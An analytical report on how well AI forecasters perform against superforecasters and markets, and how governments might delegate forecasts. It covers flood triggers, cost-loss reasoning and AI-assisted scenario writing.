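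Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, gave later standings on the benchmark's index, where a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50 points and a perfect one gets 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, the general public 62.8, and ordinary language models without special preparation a little over 61. An official who types a question into an office chatbot should expect accuracy closer to that of the ordinary models than to Cassi's. This difference may not last, since general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

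The human forecasts in the comparison date from 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The AI systems have answered different questions since then. To compare them, the institute subtracts a measure of each question's difficulty from the score on that question. For market questions, that measure is the squared error of the market price. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017. An AI system that beats the market by the same amount on other questions gets the same adjusted score.

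*Not So Fast*, which Good Judgment published a week after the parity claim, objects that the comparison doesn't reflect how superforecasters work. In 2024 they worked largely alone and answered once, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. It also complains that some "market questions" are look-ups in a data table, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. But its point about teams is a good one, because a government that hires superforecasters normally gets a team.

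The institute concedes much of this. It warned that its comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that more resolved questions could change the ranking, and that the evidence is more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published any results by early December.

### How much of the score comes from the market price

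An AI system can score well on ForecastBench's market questions, which seem to demand the most judgment, by copying the market price it receives with each question. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how many forecasters do better than the market. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after correcting for the chance that some of the 527 tests would succeed by luck. Dominus says the entries lost to the price they were given, which is slightly too harsh, because the scores compare them with the price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). Even so, 75% of entries on the published ranking scored no better than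 copying the older price would have.

Two entries did beat the market when Dominus tested them individually, Cassi's system by 0.022 and the superforecasters by 0.017. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled them out beforehand and nobody had searched the 527 entries for the luckiest. The superforecasters also had the market price, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. The comparison between Cassi's system and the superforecasters is therefore fair in this respect, but it measures what each can add to a market, not how well each forecasts without one.

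The institute runs its own baseline models with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 points with the price, less than the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. These models lack the search tools of a system like Cassi's, so their score without the price is weak evidence of how such a system would do, and better evidence of how a chatbot with no access to the news would do.

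*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measures how much a forecast improves predictions already based on the market price. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding frontier models' forecasts raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 0.1% (0.001 on a logarithmic scale). Newer models did no better than older ones. Adding superforecasters' forecasts raised that probability by about 9% in the only round with human data, which covered 23 people and 56 questions. Outside entries with research tools added somewhat more than the baseline models, though the paper describes this signal as fragile. The paper is a preprint by people who build forecasting systems.

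The AIA Forecaster, which searches the news, was less accurate than the market on a set of heavily traded questions, but averaging its forecasts with the market's prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone. A forecast can therefore be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that traders missed.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI forecaster matched the market but didn't beat it. The system's explanation for one decision included the statement that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers." According to Good Judgment, Superforecasters beat the market, partly by keeping their forecast at 100% before the September 2025 cut, when traders put the probability in the low 90s. Where a busy market exists, a ministry can use its price for free and will find it hard to improve on.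 Most policy questions have no such market, so a score that relies on market prices is a poor guide to how accurate an AI forecaster would be on them.

### The Metaculus contests

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a test that avoids several of these faults. It compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters ("bots") with ten professional human forecasters ("pros") on new questions. The pros are active forecasters with strong records. They can see and comment on each other's forecasts, unlike the ForecastBench superforecasters, who worked alone. The bots can't see the pros' forecasts or comments. Metaculus picks the bot team by its results on a separate set of questions, so that bots can't qualify through luck on the questions used for the comparison.

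For yes-or-no questions the score is 100 × ln(b / h), where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the pros gave it. At zero the two teams are equal. At −20 the bots gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the pros did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the series so far:

| Contest | Bots' average score against pros | Significant lead for pros? |
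|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In spring 2026, the bot team and the professional team answered the same 99 questions. The 95% interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been anywhere from about 5% behind to 2% ahead. In the summer, the difference was so small that two equally skilled teams would differ by at least that much 93.5% of the time by chance. In July, Good Judgment was still quoting Metaculus as saying that pros led "by a large margin", which had been true in 2025.

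Four individual professional forecasters outscored every bot in the summer contest, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the ten best, so a buyer who averages every available AI forecast may get a worse forecast than a single good one.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, another competition, which is open to anyone. It was the first AI to do so, and the result made the news. Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that it took under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. His AI beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The Cup is weaker evidence than the team contests because, as *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, each season has only about fifty questions, luck plays a considerable part, and the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best.

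### What the sceptics said

Around the start of 2026 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked its technology experts how well AI predicts the future. One of them, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, would not trust it to forecast global affairs reliably, because so much of geopolitics depends on human decisions, which often don't follow predictable patterns. That was a fair reading of the 2025 results, but it was out of date within months. In the spring contest, which covered elections, diplomacy and economics, the bots did about as well as the professional forecasters. Any difficulty in predicting human decisions also affects human forecasters.

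AI has solved important open problems in mathematics since Graham Brookie argued that it "cannot produce new information", only find patterns in what people already know. *Tetlock Among the Machines* is by a forecaster who doubted in 2025 that language models could reason their way to new insights, but who changed their mind after these results. Emerson Brooking expected AI progress to meet "something that feels like a ceiling" soon, but if forecasting has a ceiling, it is at least as high as the level of the top humans.

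Brooking also warned that a policymaker would be very poorly served by opening a language model and asking what is going to happen next, and this warning has held up better. The successful systems do a lot of research before answering, and their questions have a deadline and precise rules for what counts as a yes. An open question to a chatbot has none of this, and nobody can score the answer.

The most serious doubt about AI forecasters is whether they can handle novel situations. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company's Warren Hatch calls machines "backward looking by definition" when data is sparse and the environment is in flux. Human forecasters also have only the past to learn from, so this alone doesn't show that they would do better. But data is always sparse for the distant future, and we can't tell from the 2026 contests whether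 AI copes with that as well as people do.

### From months to decades

The tests cover very short horizons by the standards of strategic foresight. The questions in Metaculus's spring contest all resolved between January and May 2026, and the Cup has a horizon of four months. ForecastBench accepts longer horizons, but it began in July 2024, so it has not yet scored any forecast made two and a half years or more ahead. Good Judgment noted early in 2026 that the questions resolved by then were mostly short-range and rich in data, while the longer-range ones, which call for more judgment, were still open.

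Accuracy falls as forecasts extend further ahead, at least for people and markets. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. On ForecastBench, market prices from ten days earlier had a Brier score about 10% worse than the newer prices. In Tetlock's 25-year study, accuracy fell faster for some subjects than for others. No one has made comparable measurements of AI forecasters beyond the short range.

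I would not rely on a forecaster's accuracy over four months as evidence of its accuracy over 25 years. Suppose an upheaval has a constant 2% chance of happening in any four-month period. Over 25 years, or 75 such periods, the chance that it happens at least once is 78%. A forecaster who puts the four-month chance at 1% instead of 2% would have an expected Brier score only 0.0001 worse, a difference too small for any contest to detect. But a 1% chance every four months adds up to only 53% over 25 years. Two systems could therefore score the same in every tournament and still differ by 25 percentage points in their 25-year forecasts.

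Near-certain questions like these are common in the tests. About half the market questions on ForecastBench have a price within five points of 0 or 100%. Most things don't change in four months, and the standard instructions for Metaculus's own bots tell them to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for questions a few months ahead, but for 2050 it is close to the assumption that kept the IEA's solar projections too low.

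There are also reasons to expect AI to do better than people at long range. A computer can easily compound a risk over 25 years, which most of Tetlock's forecasters didn't do fully, and look up how often borders have moved in every decade since 1900. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability or trust their own reasoning too much, but human forecasters do as well. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, a company that sells AI forecasts, thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years. His view goes against his company's commercial interest, but nobody has the data to check it.

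### Why past events make a poor test

A quick way to test an AI forecaster is to ask it about the past, which forecasters call a backtest. A tester could pretend it is 2001, ask how many solar panels the world will have in 2025 and score the answer today. Developers depend on this method. FutureSearch did most of the work on its system with questions that had already resolved, according to the company's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). It can rerun the same questions after each change to the system, whereas a human forecaster would remember the answers.

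When a model is tested on past events, the outcomes may be in its training data if they happened before its training cutoff. Telling the model to ignore that information is not a reliable safeguard. Claude Opus 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use information from the intervening three months when it answered a set of questions as of October 2025. Models with cutoffs before October 2025 could answer the same questions without this problem.

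Search is another source of leaked information. A web page from 2019 may carry an update from 2023, and a search engine ranks old pages partly by what turned out to matter. Developers can reduce this leakage by giving the system a stored copy of the web from the right date. The choice of questions can also reveal later events. Someone who writes questions about 2001 today will probably ask about terrorism and Chinese growth, because they know what came next.

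Over a horizon of a few months, testers can manage these problems by using only events after the model's training cutoff and a frozen set of documents. FutureSearch still treats live tournaments as its definitive test, because the questions are open when its system answers. A clean backtest over 25 years needs a language model trained on nothing written after 2001, and today's AI forecasters have all been trained on later text that reports the outcomes. If a supplier shows a ministry that its system "would have predicted" the financial crisis, the demonstration is therefore very weak evidence that the system can forecast.

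### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is the best available test of how forecasters handle rapid change. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI had solved one by November. One such miss proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias.

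Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd's own forecasts from March 2025. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they promised in six months took six to 18 months. A ministry would have had good reason to discount their claims, because they have a financial interest in high expectations, but it would have done better to accept the claims and allow for a delay.

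A forecaster can model the causes of a change well and still misjudge its timing. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would match human abilities by comparing the growth of computing power with the amount such a system might need. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her report with foreseeing both the AI boom and its main cause. But her central estimate fell in the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. The estimate can't be scored yet because the outcome isn't known, though few people in the field would now defend it.

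Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that influential forecasts greatly overestimate how long a task AI can complete in real research work. Real projects are messier than the tests from which those forecasts extrapolate. This is a fair objection to the forecasts of the fastest progress, but it doesn't vindicate the superforecasters, who failed to predict results that anyone can check, such as proofs. In a tournament on long-term risks, superforecasters and subject experts both underestimated AI's progress by mid-2025 and overestimated that of climate technology.

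AI forecasters make the same error as humans, possibly because both start from how often something has happened before and adjust cautiously. This method works well in a stable world but badly during a boom, when the past rate is bound to be too low. Alexander adds that some experts don't think AI is a special case.

In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. AI systems had matched the score by July. They haven't clearly beaten it, so the survey question is still open, but the trend line Bastani and colleagues fitted to two years of scores came much closer than any of the three groups' forecasts. When a technology is changing this fast, a ministry should compare the AI's forecast with a simple extrapolation and ask the supplier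 to explain the difference.

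## Deciding how much to delegate

A government has much better grounds for relying on a model's forecast of a flood next week than on its forecast of electricity demand in 2045. It therefore has to decide for each question how much of the work to leave to the model. Officials can sort most questions using four tests, which they can apply before anyone runs a forecast.

### Four tests for a question

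How much to delegate depends first on whether anyone will be able to score the answer. "Will Germany hold an early federal election within four months?" will have a yes or no answer. A model can also help officials explore a question like "How will Europeans think about work in 2050?", but a probability attached to its answer would be meaningless because no one could score it.

The next step is to check whether the model has a track record at the forecast's time horizon. AI forecasters have one for questions that resolve within months. Flood models are a different kind of predictive model, and their makers can check them against decades of river measurements.

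The next test is whether the answer depends on what the government itself does. For example, a forecast of Swedish electricity demand in 2045 includes a guess about future Swedish subsidies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the American research organisation RAND, give this as one reason decision-makers have made little use of forecasts. A decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance.

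Finally, the question may be partly about values. Officials can usually split such a question, giving the factual part to a model and leaving the value judgments to those accountable to voters.

Here is how five questions come out:

| Question | Can someone score it? | Tested horizon? | Depends on the government? | Partly about values? | Most a model should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the Jamuna river in Bangladesh pass a set level within five days? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Start an action |
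| Will Germany hold an early election within four months? (asked in Stockholm) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Set a default |
| Will Sweden use more than 300 TWh of electricity in 2045? | Yes, in 2046 | No | Yes | No | Give a probability, as one opinion among several |
| Would a larger child grant raise Japan's birth rate? | Only indirectly | No | Yes | No | Draft a review of the evidence |
| How much should Swedes pay for a grid they may not need? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Gather material |

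The last column is an upper limit on delegation. The German question passes every test, but Sweden has no action to take within hours of the answer, so the foreign ministry gains little by automating its response.

### From gathering material to starting an action

At the lowest level of delegation, the model only gathers material. Officials can check what it found against the sources, and a mistake wastes some of their time, but they can't easily see what it missed.

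Delegating drafting saves more work. For example, language models did most of the writing for the RAND report, while researchers directed, checked and revised it. But a draft also determines which options appear and in what order, so an official who only corrects the text has already accepted some of the model's choices.

When officials use a model's probabilities as advice, they can compare them with outcomes and learn over time how much to rely on them. They can also consider information the model lacks, such as a conversation with a foreign minister. The weakness is that they can ignore the advice without giving a reason.

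The foreign ministry could use the model's probability by default in its planning documents, unless an analyst writes down why it should be different. This saves time on routine questions and leaves a record of every disagreement, which the ministry can score later. It works only if people overrule the model when they should, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

Letting a forecast trigger action under a preset rule speeds up the response. It also commits people before anyone knows who will benefit. But any error in the forecast directly affects spending, and the rule can't respond to events its designers didn't foresee.

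### Relief money before the flood

After a disaster, relief agencies normally assess the damage and then ask donors for money. In anticipatory action, they agree beforehand on a plan, a budget and a trigger, which is the forecast value at which the action starts. This is the fullest delegation to forecasts now in regular use. According to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), such plans went into effect 146 times in 54 countries in 2025 and released almost $120 million. Pre-arranged money still made up less than 2% of humanitarian finance, allAfrica reported in November 2026.

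One of the best-documented cases is the 2020 flood on the Jamuna, the Bangladeshi stretch of the Brahmaputra. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, organised a pilot there with money from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). It built on a trigger that the Red Cross and Red Crescent already used. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, describes its two stages:

1. Agencies would get ready if GloFAS, a European model that combines weather forecasts with a simulation of the world's rivers, gave more than a 50% chance of a severe flow about ten days later. "Severe" meant over 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days, which happens about once in five years.
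2. They would hand out the aid if Bangladesh's own flood centre predicted, five days ahead, that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

Surveys and talks with villagers had shown that at one metre above the danger level, water reaches the floors of people's houses and families have to leave. The national forecast was typically off by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the designers set the threshold 15 centimetres lower, at 0.85 metres. OCHA's data team then compared both models with floods since 1987, and the partners revised the thresholds, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data. The UN's Resident Coordinator in Bangladesh (its top official there) and its global relief chief approved the plan in late June.

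On Saturday 4 July, GloFAS put the chance of a severe flood from mid-July at 50% or more, but the national five-day forecast that day showed the river falling. The rule relied on GloFAS for the first stage, so CERF approved $5.2 million within four hours, its fastest decision ever. On 11 July the national centre predicted that the water would cross the second threshold on 15 July, and it crossed on 14 July.

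*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the 23,434 households in the cash programme got their money on 14 July. The payment covered about two weeks of food and arrived, on average, a week before the water peaked in the recipient's village. In the 2019 flood, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak. Not all the payments were early, however, and the last batch went out on 30 July.

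Pople and colleagues compared these households with others on the same lists that got nothing, mostly because they had no active account with the one payment company the World Food Programme (WFP) used. Recipients were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. The comparison wasn't randomised, and it was between early cash and no cash. A government choosing when to pay needs to compare early cash with late cash. WFP's *Impact of Anticipatory Action for Floods in Nepal* (2025) did this in a randomised trial across 138 villages. Shortly after the flood, food consumption scores were 6% higher in the villages paid early. Most of the gains faded once the other villages had been paid too.

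### False alarms, misses and an ageing threshold

The trigger performed worse when checked against past floods than it did in the 2020 season. Since 1987 the river had met the readiness condition five times, and only two of those alarms were followed by a flood that met the second condition. Three of the five floods that met the second condition had come without a readiness alarm. So 60% of the alarms were false and 60% of the floods were missed, although with only five alarms and five floods, the true rates could be very different.

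The two stages limit the damage from both false and missed alarms. If the readiness forecast raises a false alarm, agencies waste only some preparation, because no money is released until the second forecast triggers it. The second forecast can also trigger the release on its own, so agencies that miss the first alarm lose days of preparation but can still run the programme.

A threshold can also go out of date. The river passed the 0.85-metre threshold in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020, although the designers had intended that level for floods that occur about once in ten years. Hassan suspects climate change and silt in the river bed. The one-in-ten-year level is 20 centimetres higher in measurements since 1991 than in the full record. Japan's demographers had much the same problem with their fertility assumptions.

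Scott (2023) interviewed 17 people involved in the scheme for *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?* and reports that the trigger released no money in 2021 or 2022. In 2022 the UN's food and agriculture agency expected the trigger to be met and bought animal feed, which spoils. It wasn't met, and CERF didn't reimburse the agency. That same year a flash flood devastated the north-east, but the plan covered neither that area nor that type of flood. CERF paid for relief there from its ordinary emergency budget, but the government and others criticised the scheme for not acting. Many of those Scott interviewed now wanted looser rules, though few mentioned the drawbacks.

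Even this scheme isn't fully automatic. After the forecast has crossed the threshold, the Resident Coordinator can pause the release, but the money goes out if no one intervenes. Only one interviewee spoke strongly against this power to pause. Scott warns that it could let politics influence the decision or make the funding less dependable, and recommends written rules on who may intervene and on what information.

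### Nigeria, 2025

A more recent plan, for the Benue river in Nigeria's Adamawa State, uses AI directly. UN agencies and the Nigerian government agreed the plan in July 2025. Its thresholds draw on GloFAS and on Flood Hub, the service described in Google's *How AI flood forecasting can help communities in need*. WFP's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) reports that GloFAS forecast at least 3,132 cubic metres a second at the Wuroboki gauge within five days. Anticipation Hub (2025) reported that the forecasts crossed the threshold on 7 September and that the government's weather and river agencies confirmed them before any money was released. This confirmation is a human check like the one in Bangladesh, but it comes before the release and so can delay it.

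The plan released $7 million. Within 72 hours WFP had paid cash to over 83,500 people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025), though WFP's own sheet gives 73,370. The flood came as predicted, according to the workshop summary in ReliefWeb's *Nigeria*. But one correct alarm can't show how often the trigger will be wrong, and the review was a workshop of the people who had run the programme. Even they asked for an early revision of the plan and for several layers of triggers. The plan applied to only four local government areas, while floods hit 112 across the region, WFP said.

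Misses do less harm now that agencies have learned to reuse the plans. In November 2024, forecasts of Typhoon Man-yi in the Philippines didn't reach the action threshold in the 72 hours agencies needed to act before landfall. CERF redirected the $7 million it had set aside for early action to relief after the storm, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How OCHA’s anticipatory approach to predictable shocks is speeding up post-disaster response*.

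### When acting on a forecast pays

The simplest way to set a trigger is the cost-loss rule. Suppose acting costs C and, if the event comes, prevents a loss of L. If the event has probability p, acting saves p × L on average. It is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, which means when

p > C / L

If preparing for a flood costs $5 million and would prevent $20 million of losses, the threshold for acting is a 5/20, or 25%, chance of a flood. If the true chance is 30%, preparing prevents $6 million of losses on average, a gain of $1 million after the cost.

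The rule depends on the model's calibration. If the model gives a 30% chance of flooding when the true chance is 15%, the agency still acts, spending $5 million to prevent an average of $3 million in damage (0.15 × $20 million), for an average loss of $2 million. If the model gives 20% when the true chance is 40%, the agency doesn't act and gives up an average net gain of $3 million.

L is smaller than the total damage because it includes only the damage that early action would prevent and later help would not. The Nepal trial suggests that this can be a modest share of the total. C can also be smaller than the budget, because some aid is useful even if the flood doesn't come. Cash still helps a poor family, for example, though feed that spoils is wasted.

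The rule also explains why acting in two stages makes sense. Preparing costs little, so it should start at a low probability, while handing out the money should wait for a better forecast. By that logic, the 50% threshold for readiness in Bangladesh looks high, unless the extra days of preparation are worth very little. A lower threshold would have meant more false alarms and fewer misses.

### Why the rule fails for a 20-year plan

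Flood agencies can find out whether floods they forecast at 30% happen only 15% of the time. They need about 60 independent forecasts to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Severe floods are rare, but forecasters can also check predictions of ordinary river levels daily at dozens of gauges. If the model's probabilities are too high, forecasters can correct them or raise the threshold for acting before the next season.

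Drought is a harder case because a country has only one or two rainy seasons a year and the forecasts look months ahead. Agencies have delegated here too, and by June 2026 drought plans worth $21 million had triggered in five countries ahead of El Niño (OCHA, 2026). No country will have 60 droughts during an official's career, so agencies have to pool results from many countries and assume that the model makes similar errors in each.

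The cost-loss rule should produce a gain on average over many decisions, but long-range planning offers few independent ones. For plans that look 20 years ahead, 60 forecasts made one after another would take 1,200 years. A government makes many long-range decisions at once, but pensions, power lines and schools all rest on the same few forecasts of population and growth, so they tend to go wrong together. A country also builds only one national grid, so it can't average the result over many attempts.

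People also disagree about how large the loss would be. Suppose Sweden could spend 5 billion kronor on power lines that would prevent a shortage in 2045 (the figures are invented). If the shortage would cost 10 billion in lost industrial profits, the threshold for building is 50%. If the government also counts jobs in the north and higher emissions, and the loss rises to 50 billion, the threshold falls to 10%. A forecast of 30% then supports building under the larger estimate and waiting under the smaller one. Better forecasting wouldn't settle which estimate to use. There were similar disagreements in Bangladesh, where the government cared more than the UN did about medium-sized floods. But the partners there could agree on a threshold before the season and change it after seeing the results. Sweden wouldn't see the results until the lines had been standing for years.

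Sarma and colleagues recommend using long-range forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, and agreeing on observable signs that should make a government reconsider its plans. These signs can then trigger a review instead of a construction project. Sweden could decide now that if industrial companies sign contracts for more than a certain amount of power by 2030, or if an AI forecaster's estimate for 2045 moves by more than 50 TWh, the energy ministry must reopen the plan within three months. A false alarm would take some officials a few weeks to review, so the threshold could be low.

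## Scanning for signals and writing scenarios with AI

Before a ministry can agree on which signs would lead it to reopen a plan, someone has to find signs worth watching and work out what futures they point to. Language models can now do most of the reading and writing for this work. Trials so far report large time savings, but there is much less evidence on whether the resulting scenarios are good.

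### Who does what at each stage

Suppose the Swedish Energy Agency wanted new scenarios for electricity demand in 2045 and used a language model at every stage. It could divide the work like this:

| Stage | The model | The officials |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents | Searches reports, patents and news, and copies out passages that suggest a change | Choose the sources and add what only they know |
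| Grouping signals | Merges passages that report the same thing and sorts the rest by theme | Name the themes and read whatever fits none of them |
| Choosing uncertainties | Proposes a long list | Choose the few that the plan must survive |
| Drafting scenarios | Writes a story for each combination of outcomes | Correct contradictions and impossible figures |
| Checking plans | Lists how each scenario would affect each part of the plan | Decide which effects matter and what to change |

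Software has helped with the first two stages for decades. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues mention a 1997 project that used machine learning to find trends in patents. Today's systems group passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a program can find near-duplicates even when the wording differs.

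Grouping saves a lot of reading, but it can hide the signals that foresight teams most want. Almost by definition, few documents mention a weak signal. If the program ranks themes by size, a local report that a steelworks has postponed its new furnace will rank far below 400 articles about data centres.

The model also can't use information it isn't given. The grid operator's queue of connection applications is one of the best sources on future demand, but the company plans in it may be confidential. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), a lack of guidelines on AI holds back some public servants who work under confidentiality restrictions.

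### The Australian pilot

*Human–Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, by Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, describes an Australian state government's pilot of language models in a full foresight exercise. The team, which included Kevin Desouza of the Queensland University of Technology, followed a design-science approach, building a tool and refining it over repeated rounds of use. The models processed thousands of pages of policy documents and helped generate scenarios, and experts checked the output.

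QUT's *Outsmarting uncertainty* reports that staff hours fell by 60 to 70% across preparation, data collection, analysis and synthesis, and that costs fell by about 60%, partly because the government relied less on consultants. Automatically merging duplicates cut the manual work of extracting material by 95.2%. The document analysis took weeks instead of months, and the team produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four.

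Most practitioners in the 2025 survey estimated a saving of only 10 to 15%. Their estimates were probably lower partly because they used general chatbots to gather and summarise material, whereas the Australian team automated several stages. Another likely reason is that QUT has an interest in reporting large savings, since it wrote its summary for business leaders and invites them to contact the team about adopting the method.

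All these figures measure effort or volume. If the cost of the whole exercise fell by 60% while the number of scenarios doubled, each scenario cost a fifth as much as before. But a minister who receives eight scenarios instead of four has twice as much to read, and the extra four are useful only if they expose weaknesses in the plan that the first four didn't.

Picavet and colleagues also found that the tool needed human experts to oversee it and validate its output. QUT distinguishes between experts who intervene to correct and interpret the output, and experts who only supervise high-volume tasks. Supervision saves more time but makes invented or misread passages easier to miss.

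### Instant scenarios

Two staff members at the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) tried something much quicker. Each had a strategy meeting coming up, one about communications and the other about a research programme with a partner facing political change. They spent about half their time defining the purpose of the exercise and mapping three things by hand: their own organisation, the people and bodies it deals with, and outside factors such as elections. They then gave a language model seven prompts, which OECD OPSI's *Instant Scenarios* prints in full:

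1. Study this description of the organisation and its surroundings.
2. List the most important objectives for its strategy.
3. List changes among the bodies it deals with that could disrupt those objectives.
4. List the most surprising and consequential changes in the wider world that could do so.
5. Combine these into four contrasting stories with catchy names.
6. For each story, write two questions the organisation should ask itself now.
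7. Put everything in a table, with opportunities, threats and activities that might have to change.

They recommend that users correct the model after each answer and add any signals of their own. They had only minutes, and used prompts in place of research, surveys and workshops that would normally take weeks. They call the result "fast-food foresight" and write that it might be good enough for an informal discussion among critical colleagues, but not for an official publication without thorough review. They also tell readers to disclose the use of AI, check for bias and expect some useless output.

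Their motto is "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you", but their prompts leave much of the thinking to the model. In the third and fourth prompts, the model picks the most important changes, and in the sixth it picks the questions for the meeting. An official in a hurry will probably accept most of its choices.

The page also warns that language models don't do research, which is out of date because current models can search the web. The obvious improvement is to have the model cite a source for every present-day trend behind the changes it lists. The two staff members did not measure the quality of the scenarios, so their account is evidence only that the method is fast and that experienced practitioners found it useful.

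### Simulated participants

A model can also take the role of participants in a workshop. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* using the Futures Wheel, an exercise in which participants start from a development and repeatedly ask what would happen next. They applied it to four AI products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that matches people who want to die with providers.

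Each exercise used six copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Each copy had a one-word attitude to AI, such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic", and no access to the others' answers. In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were negative. After three rounds, a model sorted the consequences into risks and benefits and removed duplicates. The researchers ran the exercise 30 times per product. On average, a run produced 86 to 110 consequences, which yielded 27 to 47 distinct risks.

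Domain experts working without AI found 7 to 17 risks per product, and laypeople found 14 to 20. When the experts could ask an AI for suggestions, they found 23 to 32. Other experts then rated the risks without knowing who or what had produced them. They judged 93% of the simulated participants' risks to be "systemic", meaning the risks could spread widely through society. For the griefbot, they judged only 12% of the unaided experts' risks to be systemic. But they rated the human-generated risks as more likely and more severe, though less original.

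Part of the model's lead may come from wording. The researchers told the simulated participants to end each chain with a systemic consequence and defined the term for them. The model also used phrases like "regulatory fragmentation", which sound systemic regardless of the risk they describe. Seven senior specialists reviewed the three less mature products and rated about 75% of the risks the model generated as systemic. They rejected some as too generic, such as data breaches, which could happen with any AI product.

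The specialists also added 19 risks to the model's 85. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse, and whether the school or the police would find out. Another pointed out that families and religious communities have traditionally arranged funerals, and that griefbots might take over this work.

Environmental effects were almost absent from the model's answers. The researchers also tried GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3, and both had the same gap. More runs wouldn't have filled it, because the themes hardly varied between runs and the number of distinct risks levelled off after about 20. Only a human specialist mentioned electronic waste from discarded toys. Participants without AI had a different gap, naming no political or economic risks.

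### Invented signals and missing sources

Language models sometimes make up sources. In August 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte that contained invented quotations and references to research that doesn't exist. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee (Orland, 2025, *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*). The report reviewed an existing system, so a specialist could recognise a false reference. Invented signals in foresight are harder to catch because few readers know enough about an obscure sign of change to notice that it is false.

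QUT recommends that officials be able to trace every insight to a source document, but it also suggests using hallucinations to explore unconventional risks. This is reasonable for scenarios, which are fictional, but would be a mistake for signals because officials would then be responding to something that never happened.

A program can check that each quoted passage appears word for word in its source, and officials can check a random sample of signals to see whether they reflect what their sources mean. If officials check 60 signals and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the whole collection are faulty. If 5% were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 sound signals would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

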